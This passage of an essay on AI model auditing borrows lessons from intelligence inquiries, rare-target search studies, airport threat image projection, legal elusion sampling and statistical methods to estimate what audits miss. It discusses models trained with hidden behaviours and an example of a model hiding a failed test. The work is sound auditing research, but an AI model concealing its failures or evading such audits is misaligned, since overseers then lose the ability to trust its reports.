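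The two public accounts also differ on what MI5 officers thought at the time. Anderson, relying on MI5's reviews, reported that the officers had thought the intelligence concerned either innocent activity or ordinary crime. He had read many of the underlying documents but had not interviewed the people who made the decisions. Saunders heard from them in closed session and learned that they had considered a possible link to terrorism. He concluded that MI5's official position was sometimes a justification made up afterwards.

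This matters for any organisation that reviews its own misses, because a manager who reconstructs a decision later may make it seem neater and more forgivable than it was. The short reasons that audit reviewers record for their dismissals would help too, especially with a rough probability added. They would show whether a reviewer missed the signal or saw it and judged it unimportant.

### Was the workload to blame?

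An MI5 officer told Saunders that the team covering Manchester was "struggling to cope" in 2017. Priority investigations left the team little time for new leads or for intelligence about closed subjects. Before the attack, the officer had told a manager they were worried that something would inevitably happen.

Even so, Saunders accepted MI5's evidence that pressure on staff did not cause any of the key mistakes about Abedi. The pressure had at most an indirect effect. MI5 was concentrating on people returning from Syria, which may be one reason it underestimated the threat from people returning from Libya. Saunders thought the bar for investigating them was too high and too crude.

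A much lower bar would also have caused problems. According to Professional Security, counter-terrorism police counted travellers from Manchester to Libya over three months in late 2016 and found 544 males aged 16 to 30. Opening a separate investigation into each of them would have more than doubled MI5's number of investigations into Islamist terrorism. Saunders warned against treating every item of intelligence as the worst case, because staff would then have less time for the leads where they could make the most difference.

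Anderson raises a similar concern about the reforms that followed. More data and wider sharing will probably produce more leads, and processing them may take staff away from priority investigations. He could not say whether the extra leads would be good enough to justify that.

More attention doesn't guarantee success either. Khuram Butt, who led the London Bridge attack in June 2017, was the main subject of a live MI5 investigation. MI5 had suspended the investigation twice for more urgent work but reopened it a month before the attack. Anderson reports that intelligence from the two weeks before it gave no sign of the plot. An auditor can likewise choose the right finding for a full check and still miss what it means.

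### Giving closed cases a way back

An agency with limited staff has to close cases, and new information may then go to a file that nobody reads. Anderson describes this as a known risk at MI5, which has introduced rules since 2015 to reduce it. When MI5 closes a case, it records how much risk remains, and it may leave some automatic monitoring in place.

One such measure is a travel alert, which MI5 could have requested for Abedi but did not after he left for Libya in April 2017. An alert on his return would have allowed police to question and search him at the airport. Saunders thought a stop would have had a low but not zero chance of disrupting the attack.

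An agency can also collect information about someone without formally opening a case. In 2015 and 2016 MI5 treated Abedi as a fairly important contact in another investigation and gathered information about him, but it did not formally reopen his file. Saunders points out that because there was no open case to close, MI5 never made the formal risk assessment that closure requires. It also never reached the point at which staff would have considered referring him to Prevent, the government's programme for steering people away from terrorism.

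Information also got lost between organisations. During an earlier investigation, police found messages between Abedi and a man later convicted of terrorism offences. The police said they had no reason to think they had failed to pass the messages to MI5, MI5 said it never received them, and neither had a record that could settle it. Saunders found that the police probably had not passed them on, although he doubted that the messages would have changed MI5's assessment much.

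An audit could include a way to reopen dismissed findings with little extra work. Suppose a reviewer dismisses a feature labelled "concealment" because it seems to respond to detective stories. Later, a probe flags a transcript in which the model hides a failed test, and the same feature is active. Software that stores dismissed findings with their evidence can automatically reopen the earlier finding and show both to the same person.

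Reopening has to be selective, or the queue will fill up again. If reviewers dismissed 9,000 findings and 3.5% were flagged for another look, the rate at which MI5's process flagged closed subjects, they would have 315 to screen again. Screening them at one minute each would take just over five hours, but giving each one a full two-hour check would take 630 hours. A trigger finds only cases with new evidence, so an audit would also need to check a sample of the others.

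### Do structured methods help?

Inquiries often recommend that analysts think more carefully about the evidence they have, and intelligence agencies teach structured techniques for doing so. A well-known one is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and all the evidence, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. This is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

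A feature that is active when a model conceals a mistake could represent deception, any discussion of mistakes, or formal apologies. If the feature is also strongly active in a transcript where the model openly admits a mistake, that counts against deception but is consistent with the other two explanations. A transcript where the model lies about something other than a mistake would further separate the explanations. The method encourages an auditor to look for such cases instead of collecting more examples of concealment.

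Experimental results for the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) are disappointing, although the idea is sensible. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or no particular method on a task with known probabilities. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. Evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and there was some sign that it made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

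*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) also compared analysts who used ACH with those who did not. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the other group's probability estimates were slightly more accurate. The two papers appear to draw on the same analysts, so they should probably count as one experiment. An earlier experiment, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analysis* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008), found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only in people without experience as analysts.

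ACH may still be useful despite these results. The analysts had only recently learned it, and a short task with neat probabilities is unlike months of work on incomplete and possibly deceptive reports. The method might also help colleagues find flaws in an argument, even if it doesn't improve anyone's estimate. But people running an audit shouldn't assume a form with rows and columns will make their reviewers more accurate.

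Mandel and colleagues got much better results by adjusting the analysts' answers with simple statistics. They began by making each person's probabilities consistent. Suppose a reviewer gives four competing explanations chances of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%. These add up to 140%, even though only one explanation can be true. Subtracting ten points from each gives 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, which add up to 100%.

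They then averaged the corrected estimates of several analysts. If the right answer is 70% and three people say 50%, 80% and 95%, they are off by an average of about 18 points, but their average of 75% is off by only 5. Together, correcting and averaging the estimates reduced the average error by 61%.

Averaging works only if people make their estimates separately and err in different directions. If all three reviewers read the same misleading label before looking at the evidence, their estimates may all be too high. Averaging also takes more time. Three people would need 500 hours to screen all 10,000 findings, so an audit would have to reserve averaging for findings where a wrong decision matters most.

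### What inquiries can and cannot show

Hindsight bias affects all three cases. The Senate Intelligence Committee acknowledged that the reports on Abdulmutallab had been among thousands of others and that officials had judged other threats more pressing. Officials called Hasan's emails "fairly benign", while Mother Jones' *Internal Documents Reveal How the FBI Blew Fort Hood* found them chilling, but both readings came from people who knew about the shooting.

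Hindsight doesn't explain every missed lead, though. Embassy staff in Abuja recommended the No Fly List before the flight, agents in San Diego pressed colleagues in Washington about Hasan before the shooting, and an MI5 officer suspected an urgent threat before the bombing. Warnings recorded at the time are much better evidence that a signal was visible than an inquiry's later reading of the file. They are still weaker evidence than they seem, because officials also raise concerns about many people who turn out to be harmless, and no inquiry counts those.

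Inquiries also examine failures far more often than successes, and Anderson shows how this can mislead. MI5 and the police had stopped 20 Islamist plots in the previous four years, and in the overwhelming majority the plotters were under active investigation. Masood and Abedi, who carried out their attacks, were both closed subjects. Judging only by completed attacks would have made MI5's priorities look much worse than they were, and might have suggested moving staff from active subjects to closed ones.

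The foiled plots are also a biased sample. Most foiled plotters are active subjects because MI5 investigates them once it finds the plot, so we can't tell from their status how many MI5 had ranked highly before it learned of their plans.

Anderson's report allows a rough estimate of how often the whole system succeeded. From the Westminster attack in March 2017 to October of that year, the authorities stopped seven plots and failed to stop five, a success rate of 58%. One of the five was the attack on worshippers near a mosque in Finsbury Park. The attacker was unknown to MI5, which did not then lead investigations into that kind of extremism. The true rate could be higher or lower, because some of the seven plots might have collapsed without intervention, and nobody can count the plots that people abandoned before anyone noticed.

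An agency may identify a weakness and still not fix it. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examined the 2017 attacks and found it "striking" how many of the issues had come up more than a decade earlier, according to PoliticsHome's *Government failed to act on past recommendations* (2018). MI5 had been trying different ways to keep track of lower-priority subjects since at least 2007.

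## How can an audit measure what it has missed?

An audit should estimate its misses before the developer releases the model, unlike an inquiry that discovers missed leads after an attack. A reviewer may open an important finding and wrongly dismiss it, or nobody may open it. More careful reading helps only with wrong dismissals and a wider search only with unopened findings, so an audit has to measure the two separately.

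In the running example, the filter with 95% recall passes 518 of the 10,000 findings to reviewers, including 19 of the 20 important ones, and leaves about 9,480 unread. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 30% of the important findings they see, they lose about six, compared with the one lost by the filter. The audit's overall recall is then 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%.

### Why people miss rare targets

A 30% loss is realistic for some tasks. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that people in that experiment missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep correctly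 answering "no" give up sooner.

Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, people without the key missed 31% of the tools and people with it missed 10%. Many of the misses were therefore slips, in which people noticed the tool just after answering "no". Participants answered in under three seconds on average, so a reviewer who spends a minute on each finding should slip less often. Even so, an undo button is easy to add to review software.

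In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. The mammograms had fictitious names, and no radiologist reported recognising one as a test. The extra cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session, knowing that it was a study.

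The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% in the session. In the session, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers they had missed at work, and at least one found each of the other eight, so the missed cancers were visible. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, since the session differed from normal work in other ways. But the radiologists believed the cases at work were real patients, so they probably tried at least as hard there.

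Detection may be even worse for the rarest targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) studied a game in which players look for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Important findings make up 0.2% of the findings in the running example, and any one kind of important finding would be rarer still. However, players have less reason to be careful than auditors do.

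Not every study finds this effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer targets, perhaps because its task was easy. Feedback may also matter. In the experiments in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people who learned after each answer whether they were right missed more targets when targets became rarer. People who got no feedback didn't miss more targets, but they raised more false alarms.

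Auditors rarely learn whether they were right, and the evidence is mixed on whether this will lead them to flag too much or too little. Cox's result might suggest too much, but the rare targets in that study appeared in 20% of the pictures, which is far from rare by an audit's standards. Fleck and Mitroff also gave no feedback, and their participants still missed more of the rare targets. An audit should therefore measure its own reviewers' miss rate rather than assume it is 30%.

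The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven remedies, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback, but this also increased false alarms. Reviewers could start each audit session with a few minutes of practice on known cases, provided they have time to deal with the extra flags.

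It also helps to know how a reviewer missed something. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes eye-tracking studies that divide radiologists' misses into three types: the radiologist never looks at the tumour, glances at it for less than about half a second, or examines it at length and still decides it is harmless. Review software could similarly record which snippets a reviewer opened and for how long. A reviewer who never opened the revealing snippet needs a better display, while one who read and dismissed it may need training or a second opinion.

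Reviewers can also miss something obvious when they are looking for something else. In one of Wolfe's examples, researchers added a picture of a gorilla to a chest scan, and 20 of the 24 radiologists searching for lung nodules did not report it. A reviewer told to look for deception might similarly miss a different problem.

### Planted findings

An audit can measure wrong dismissals by adding cases with known answers to the queue. The idea is old. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote a 1964 remark that people had often suggested using artificial signals to improve the work of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

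Many airports now do this with threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item, and the software immediately shows whether it was projected. This gives screeners some practice at finding targets and measures their hit rate, the share of projected items they find. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low.

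Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), tested whether the hit rate measures real skill. They analysed about 1.2 million projections to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

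Buser and colleagues needed about 100 projections per screener to compare individual screeners with a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between screeners. By the end of the four years they needed 189, because most screeners were scoring so high that they were hard to tell apart.

An audit with only a few reviewers can measure their recall as a group instead of individually. Suppose the audit adds 50 findings already known to be important, and the reviewers keep 40 of them. Their recall is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67 to 89%, and screening the 50 takes less than an hour. If they also confirm 12 of the other findings they screen as important, those findings probably included about 12 / 0.8, or 15, important ones, so the reviewers wrongly dismissed about three.

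The planted findings could come from models that researchers have given a hidden behaviour, such as those in AuditBench. Auditors would run their usual tools on such a model, use full checks to find the results that reveal the behaviour, and add these to the queue in the same format as the other findings. They should also include harmless findings from the same model, just as Evans and colleagues included 50 healthy mammograms. Otherwise, reviewers might learn to recognise the model instead of the problem, and auditors would not learn how often reviewers raise false alarms.

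Buser and colleagues warn that immediate feedback can mislead screeners, because one who learns that a suspicious item was not a projection may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. An audit could avoid this by revealing the planted findings at the end of the day, before anyone starts a full check on one.

### Are planted cases easier than real ones?

The main objection to planted findings is that reviewers may catch them more easily than real ones, as happens in airport baggage screening. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images with projected threats. The screeners judged about a third to be unrealistic. In some, the projected item appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top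 of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags.

At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests and a higher share of the projected ones. The projections overstated how many real threats screeners would catch but were still useful for comparing screeners.

The same bias would make an audit too optimistic. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted findings but only 60% of real ones. If they confirm 12 important findings, an auditor using the 80% rate will estimate that they dismissed three, when they actually dismissed eight. Planted findings are therefore better for comparing two reviewers, or two versions of the review software, than for estimating how many important findings remain.

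A behaviour deliberately added to a model can also be harder to find than it would be in a real model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that the way researchers train such models changes what interpretability tools can find. Across 19 small models, the logit lens revealed the hidden behaviour better in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The behaviour might therefore be harder to find with this tool in a clumsily trained model than in a realistic one. But some training on invented documents left traces of the behaviour in activations even on unrelated text, which would make it easier to find with other tools.

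Wang and colleagues recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers, rather than on examples to imitate, and then mixing the trained model's weights with the original's:

mixed weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

A q of 1 keeps the full hidden behaviour, and a q of 0 removes it. Auditors could make the test harder by planting findings from versions with several values of q and measuring how recall changes as the behaviour becomes fainter. A reviewer who catches 90% of the obvious cases and 40% of the faint ones should not report the average, 65%, as their recall on real findings. Even this harder test covers only behaviours that someone thought to build.

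### Sampling the findings nobody opened

Planted findings show how well reviewers judge what they see. To learn about the 9,480 findings that nobody opened, auditors can check a random sample of them. If a sample of 300 includes three important findings, the 9,480 probably include about 95. More often, the sample will contain no important ones, and the auditors will have to decide how reassuring that is.

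Let p be the share of unread findings that are important. The chance that n random findings include none is about (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. In the running example, 300 clean samples give an upper limit of 1%, so the unread pile could still contain about 95 important findings, nearly five times as many as the whole audit has. Reducing the limit to 20 findings takes about 1,400 clean samples, or 24 hours at a minute each.

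The next table shows the chance that a random sample contains at least one important finding.

| Important findings among the 9,480 | Sample of 300 (5 hours) | Sample of 1,422 (24 hours) | Sample of 4,740 (79 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 15% | 50% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 97% |
| 10 | 28% | 80% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 47% | 96% | Over 99% |

Random sampling can't rule out a rare danger, although it can show that a problem is uncommon. If the unread pile of 9,480 findings contains one that reveals a serious hidden behaviour, auditors would have to read about 9,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The filter in the running example catches 95% of important findings and misses only one on average, but auditors couldn't demonstrate this. If 24 hours of sampling turned up no important findings, they could conclude only that the filter had caught 19 and missed no more than about 20, a recall of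 at least about half.

These figures also depend on the reviewer recognising every important finding in the sample. If one-minute screening misses 30% of them, the limit rises from 3 / n to 3 / (0.7n). Lowering the limit to 20 would then take about 2,030 clean samples, or 34 hours. Planting important findings in the sample would help the auditors estimate the share that screening misses.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit in place of a best guess in later calculations, even out of caution, may lead to worse decisions. A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, which describes what rates were plausible before sampling, and updates it with the data. If the auditors treat all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, 300 clean samples give an average estimate of about 31 important findings in the unread pile. Another standard prior, designed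 to assume little, gives about 16. The estimate depends so much on the choice of prior that neither number is very informative. The paper recommends using whatever real knowledge is available, which here could include how the filter did on planted findings.

### What lawyers learned from their discarded documents

Lawyers have the same problem on a larger scale. In a US lawsuit, each side must search its records for documents relevant to the other side's requests. Software learns from reviewers' decisions and puts the documents most likely to be relevant first, and the reviewers stop reading once they are finding few relevant ones. Lawyers often check the result with an elusion sample, a random sample of the documents nobody read.

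*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of electronic discovery specialists, gives the example of a sample of 1,078 documents in which reviewers find three that are relevant. The true rate could be from 0.06% to 0.81%, so the unread documents probably include between 60 and 810 relevant ones. This range may be precise enough for a lawsuit, where the aim is a reasonable search, but an audit looking for a single dangerous behaviour needs much more precision.

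An elusion sample also says nothing about relevant documents that a reviewer read and rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by the consultant Douglas Forrest, illustrates this with a hypothetical search of five million documents:

| What happened to the documents | Number | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked them relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
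| Reviewers marked them irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read them | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Lawyers who sampled only the unread pile would assume that all 250,000 documents marked relevant really were relevant and that no relevant ones had been rejected. They would estimate recall as 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. The estimate from all three samples is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

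Forrest has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, who often want stricter tests, and chose an example with a very high error rate. But he also cites a real case that the law firm Redgrave studied in 2026. An elusion sample gave an estimated recall of 100%. When an expert reviewed a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how earlier reviewers had classified each document, recall was 64%. The software had not discarded any relevant documents in the sample, so the missed documents were ones that reviewers had wrongly marked as irrelevant.

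A 2018 court order, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, set out a better test. According to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost*, the lawyers mix 500 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 500 they marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody read. An expert then reviews them without knowing which group each came from, because someone who knows that a document has already been rejected may be inclined to reject it again. Courts in two later cases, about Uber and insulin prices, refused to accept an elusion sample alone and required this approach.

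An audit could use the same three groups. If its reviewers dismissed 480 of the 518 findings that passed the filter, a second reviewer could re-read all 480 in eight hours, without sampling. The audit should mix in some planted findings, or some that the first reviewers kept, so that the second reviewer doesn't expect every finding to be unimportant.

### Using AI labels to choose the sample

An audit could also use stratified sampling within the unread pile, dividing the findings into groups and sampling each group at its own rate. Suppose a second AI reviewer picks out the 500 most suspicious of the 9,480 unread findings. People then check 200 of those 500 and 100 of the other 8,980. Each important finding they identify in the suspicious group counts as 2.5 important findings, and each one in the other group counts as about 90. If they identify two in the suspicious group and none in the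 other, the estimate for the whole unread pile is five.

If the AI reviewer is good, this finds more important findings than checking a simple random 300, but it weakens the guarantee about everything else. If 100 samples from the 8,980 less suspicious findings include nothing important, that group could still contain up to about 269 important ones. If 300 random samples from the whole pile included nothing important, the limit for the whole pile would be 95. Auditors should therefore check more of the suspicious group if they mainly want to find problems, and more of the rest if they want to know what the AI reviewer overlooks.

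Importance sampling extends this idea by giving each case its own chance of selection, then weighting the result by one divided by that chance. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used it to choose which images people see when judging explanations of features in vision models. This cut the number of images needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about 13. A statistical method for combining noisy ratings cut the number of ratings per image by a further factor of three, so the total number of ratings fell by a factor of about 40. The study measured how well explanations fit, so auditors shouldn't expect similar savings when looking for a few dangerous findings among thousands.

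### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

An audit can also have an AI system label every finding and use a small human sample to correct the total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. Let f be the AI's label for a finding, which is 1 if the AI thinks the finding has some property and 0 if not, and let Y be the correct label from a person. N findings have only an AI label, and a random n have both. The estimated share with the property is

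(average of f over the N findings) − (average of f − Y over the n findings)

The first average is what the AI reports, and the second measures how far it is off. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √[variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N]

Suppose auditors want to know what share of 10,000 automated explanations are faulty. People check a random 300 and judge 120 of them, or 40%, to be faulty. An AI labels 150 of the same 300 as faulty. It misses nine of the 120 faulty ones and wrongly includes 39 sound ones, so it overstates the share by (39 − 9) / 300, or ten percentage points. The AI labels 48% of the other 9,700 explanations as faulty, and subtracting the ten points gives a corrected estimate of 38%.

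The variance of f − Y is 0.15, and the variance of f is about 0.25, so the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.15 / 300 + 0.25 / 9,700) ≈ 4.5 percentage points

The human labels alone would give an estimate of 40% with a margin of 5.5 points. To reduce the margin to 4.5 points without the AI, people would have to check about 457 explanations instead of 300. The saving is modest because the AI disagreed with people on 16% of the explanations.

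This method is safer than correcting for known error rates, which suits AI reviews of transcripts, because it measures the AI's errors on the findings being audited instead of using error rates from another dataset. But it requires the human sample to be random and the human labels to be correct. If people wrongly accept 10% of faulty explanations, the audit will underestimate how many are faulty, no matter how many AI labels it adds.

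The original method can also do worse than using only the human labels if the AI labels poorly. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the AI's labels by a number λ chosen from the data. A λ of 0 ignores the AI, and a λ of 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that for any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased (correct on average), even if the AI is biased. In the example, the best λ is about 0.66, which reduces the margin of error to about 4.0 points, the same as checking about 560 explanations by hand would give.

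*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several AI systems with different costs. Within one budget, it chooses which systems to use on each case and sends people more of the cases where those systems leave the most uncertainty. An audit could use it to decide when a panel of AI reviewers is worth paying for.

None of this helps much with rare dangers. Suppose a second AI reviewer reads the 9,480 unread findings and flags 2%, or about 190. People check a random 300, including six that the AI flagged, and find nothing important. The corrected estimate is 2% − 2%, or zero, but the margin of error is 1.6 percentage points, or about 150 findings, which is worse than the limit of 95 from the human sample alone. Choosing the best λ doesn't help either, because a sample with no important findings gives no reason to use the AI's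 labels.

People could instead screen all 190 flagged findings, which would take just over three hours. If they found nothing important, they would still need to know the AI's recall to draw any conclusion about the rest. Suppose the AI had flagged 90% of planted findings. If real findings were just as easy to flag and the AI missed each one independently, it would have only a 1% chance of missing both if there were two important findings, so people could be fairly confident that the pile contained at most one. But if the important findings all had the same misleading label, the AI could miss every one of them, and only the random sample would still give a valid limit on how many there were.

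## How should a fixed number of review hours be divided?

Auditors can use random samples and planted findings to learn what they have missed, but this takes hours that experts could spend confirming findings. To compare uses of their time, auditors need a rough estimate of what an hour of checking is worth.

### Value per hour

Let p be the chance that a finding is real, h the harm if it is real and everyone ignores it, c the chance that checking a real finding changes a decision, and t the hours needed. A check prevents harm only if the finding is real and someone acts differently as a result, so

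value per hour = p × h × c / t

Suppose one finding is probably real but minor, with p = 0.9, h = 1, c = 0.2 and t = 2. Checking it is worth 0.9 × 1 × 0.2 / 2, or 0.09 per hour. Another is probably false but would be serious if real, with p = 0.05, h = 50, c = 0.8 and t = 4. Checking it is worth 0.05 × 50 × 0.8 / 4, or 0.5 per hour. Moving an hour from the first finding to the second therefore gains 0.41. The same argument applies to any pair, so auditors should start with the finding that has the highest value per hour and work down until the hours run out.

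The factor c is easy to overlook. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, combined an AI model's readings of 500 chest X-rays with those of five radiologists. In the tenth of cases where a radiologist and the model disagreed most, the radiologist's opinion had no effect on the best decision 11% of the time when a missed disease and a false alarm were equally bad. When false alarms were five times worse, it had no effect 97% of the time, although the radiologists knew just as much.

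When a radiologist could review only 10% of cases and both types of error were equally bad, choosing the cases where the review was most likely to change the decision gained 0.088 points per case. Choosing the cases where the radiologist would add the most information gained 0.046, not much better than the 0.039 from choosing at random.

If a developer will release a model whatever the audit finds, c is zero and every check has zero value under the rule. Auditors can avoid this problem by having the developer agree in advance on what each kind of confirmed finding would trigger, such as a delay or more training. They can also count the decisions of regulators and customers who read the report.

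### When the estimates are wrong

Nobody knows p or h precisely. The table shows how errors in estimating them affect the grave finding, which has to stay above 0.09 to keep its place.

| True values | Value per hour |
|---|---|
| p = 0.05, h = 50, as estimated | 0.50 |
| p = 0.01, h = 50 | 0.10 |
| p = 0.05, h = 10 | 0.10 |
| p = 0.02, h = 20 | 0.08 |

Either estimate alone could be five times too high without changing the order. But if both are two and a half times too high, the minor finding should come first.

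Ranking also favours findings whose value has been overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the top-ranked option is worth less than its estimate on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85 on average, and with 10,000 such options that figure would be nearly 4.

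Auditors can correct for this by comparing past estimates with results. If reviewers gave a group of findings a 30% chance of being real and only a tenth were, p should be 10% for the next such finding. Cutting every estimate by the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged, so the correction improves the order only if some tools or reviewers exaggerate more than others. Even a uniform correction matters for deciding when to stop reviewing. *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly finds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to choose well or to estimate the value of what was chosen.

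The gradient, the model's calculated sensitivity to a small change, may be a better source for p. Researchers usually pick SAE features because their activity correlates with some behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested whether this correlation predicts what happens when someone switches a feature off. Predictions from correlation got the direction of the effect right in only 17 to 35% of cases, worse than a coin toss, while predictions from the gradient got it right in 91 to 97%. Calculating the gradient takes one extra pass through the model per prompt, so an audit could do it for every flagged feature before a person reviews any. The gradient estimates a feature's effect on a chosen output, but it doesn't show whether the feature's name is right.

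Any ranking should also have to beat a simple alternative. *CT0* (2026) used an AI model to rank groups of cybersecurity alerts when only a quarter of the groups could be reviewed. The model's top quarter included 6.0% of the groups linked to real attacks. Ranking by the number of alerts in each group would have included 42.4%, and a random quarter about 25%. The model was given only alert types and rough counts, but an audit that ranks findings by their names alone gives its model similarly little evidence.

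### Limiting false discoveries

Statisticians also choose among thousands of candidates by limiting how many of the chosen ones are false. A p-value (unrelated to p above) is the chance of seeing evidence at least as strong as what was observed if the finding were false. Accepting every finding with a p-value under 5% would let through about 499 of the 9,980 unimportant findings in the running example, as the 95% filter does.

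Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false findings among those accepted. Their procedure sorts m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ q × k / m

where q is the share of false findings that the auditors will tolerate. The auditors then accept the first k findings. Suppose there are ten findings and q is 10%.

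| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.05 |

If the other five p-values are all above 0.2, the auditors accept four findings. They would accept two under the older Bonferroni correction, which applies the strictest limit, 0.01, to every p-value.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a related method to features that might distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones. The method gives each feature a synthetic double that has the same relationship to the other features but no link to the reviews' labels, and accepts features that clearly outperform their doubles. With q at 10%, it accepted 129 of 512 features. Those 512 were the most active of 32,768, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that selecting by activity may miss rare but important features, which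 are the most valuable to find in an audit. The method also models the features' activity with bell curves, although SAE features are usually at zero, so the 10% limit may not hold exactly.

Conformal selection takes its p-values from cases with known answers. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, start with any model that scores candidates. For auditors, the next step would be to score n findings that experts have already labelled. If no scores are tied, a new finding's p-value is

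(1 + number of unimportant labelled findings with a higher score) / (n + 1)

Suppose the auditors have 199 labelled findings and ten new ones, and set q at 20%. No unimportant labelled finding scores higher than the best new one, so its p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. Three score higher than the second and nine higher than the third, giving p-values of 0.02 and 0.05. All three p-values are within the Benjamini–Hochberg limits of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. If 30 score higher than the fourth and more than 40 score higher than each of the rest, the auditors select the top three.

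The extra work is necessary because a model can be reliable on average and still be wrong about most of what it selects. Jin and Candès used a set of molecules in which only 3% were active against HIV. When they selected the molecules that a standard method labeled active with 90% confidence, about 80% of those selected were actually inactive. Even at 99% confidence, more than 35% were inactive.

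### Why these limits don't suit a search for rare dangers

Conformal selection needs many labelled findings when the targets are rare. To accept 20 of 10,000 findings at q = 10%, their p-values must be at most 0.1 × 20 / 10,000, or 0.0002. With n labelled findings, the lowest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1), so even a perfect scoring model would need about 5,000 labelled findings. Labelling them with full checks would take 10,000 hours.

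The labelled findings must also be comparable to the new ones, and findings from another model, or from models that researchers have trained to misbehave, may not be. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has a similar problem, because calculating a p-value requires knowing how strong the evidence looks when a finding is false. Méloux and colleagues argue for testing findings against explicit alternatives. An auditor could, for example, run the same tools on a copy of the model with random weights to see how convincing a finding can look when the model has learned nothing. This test is little help, though, in catching findings that give a real feature the wrong name.

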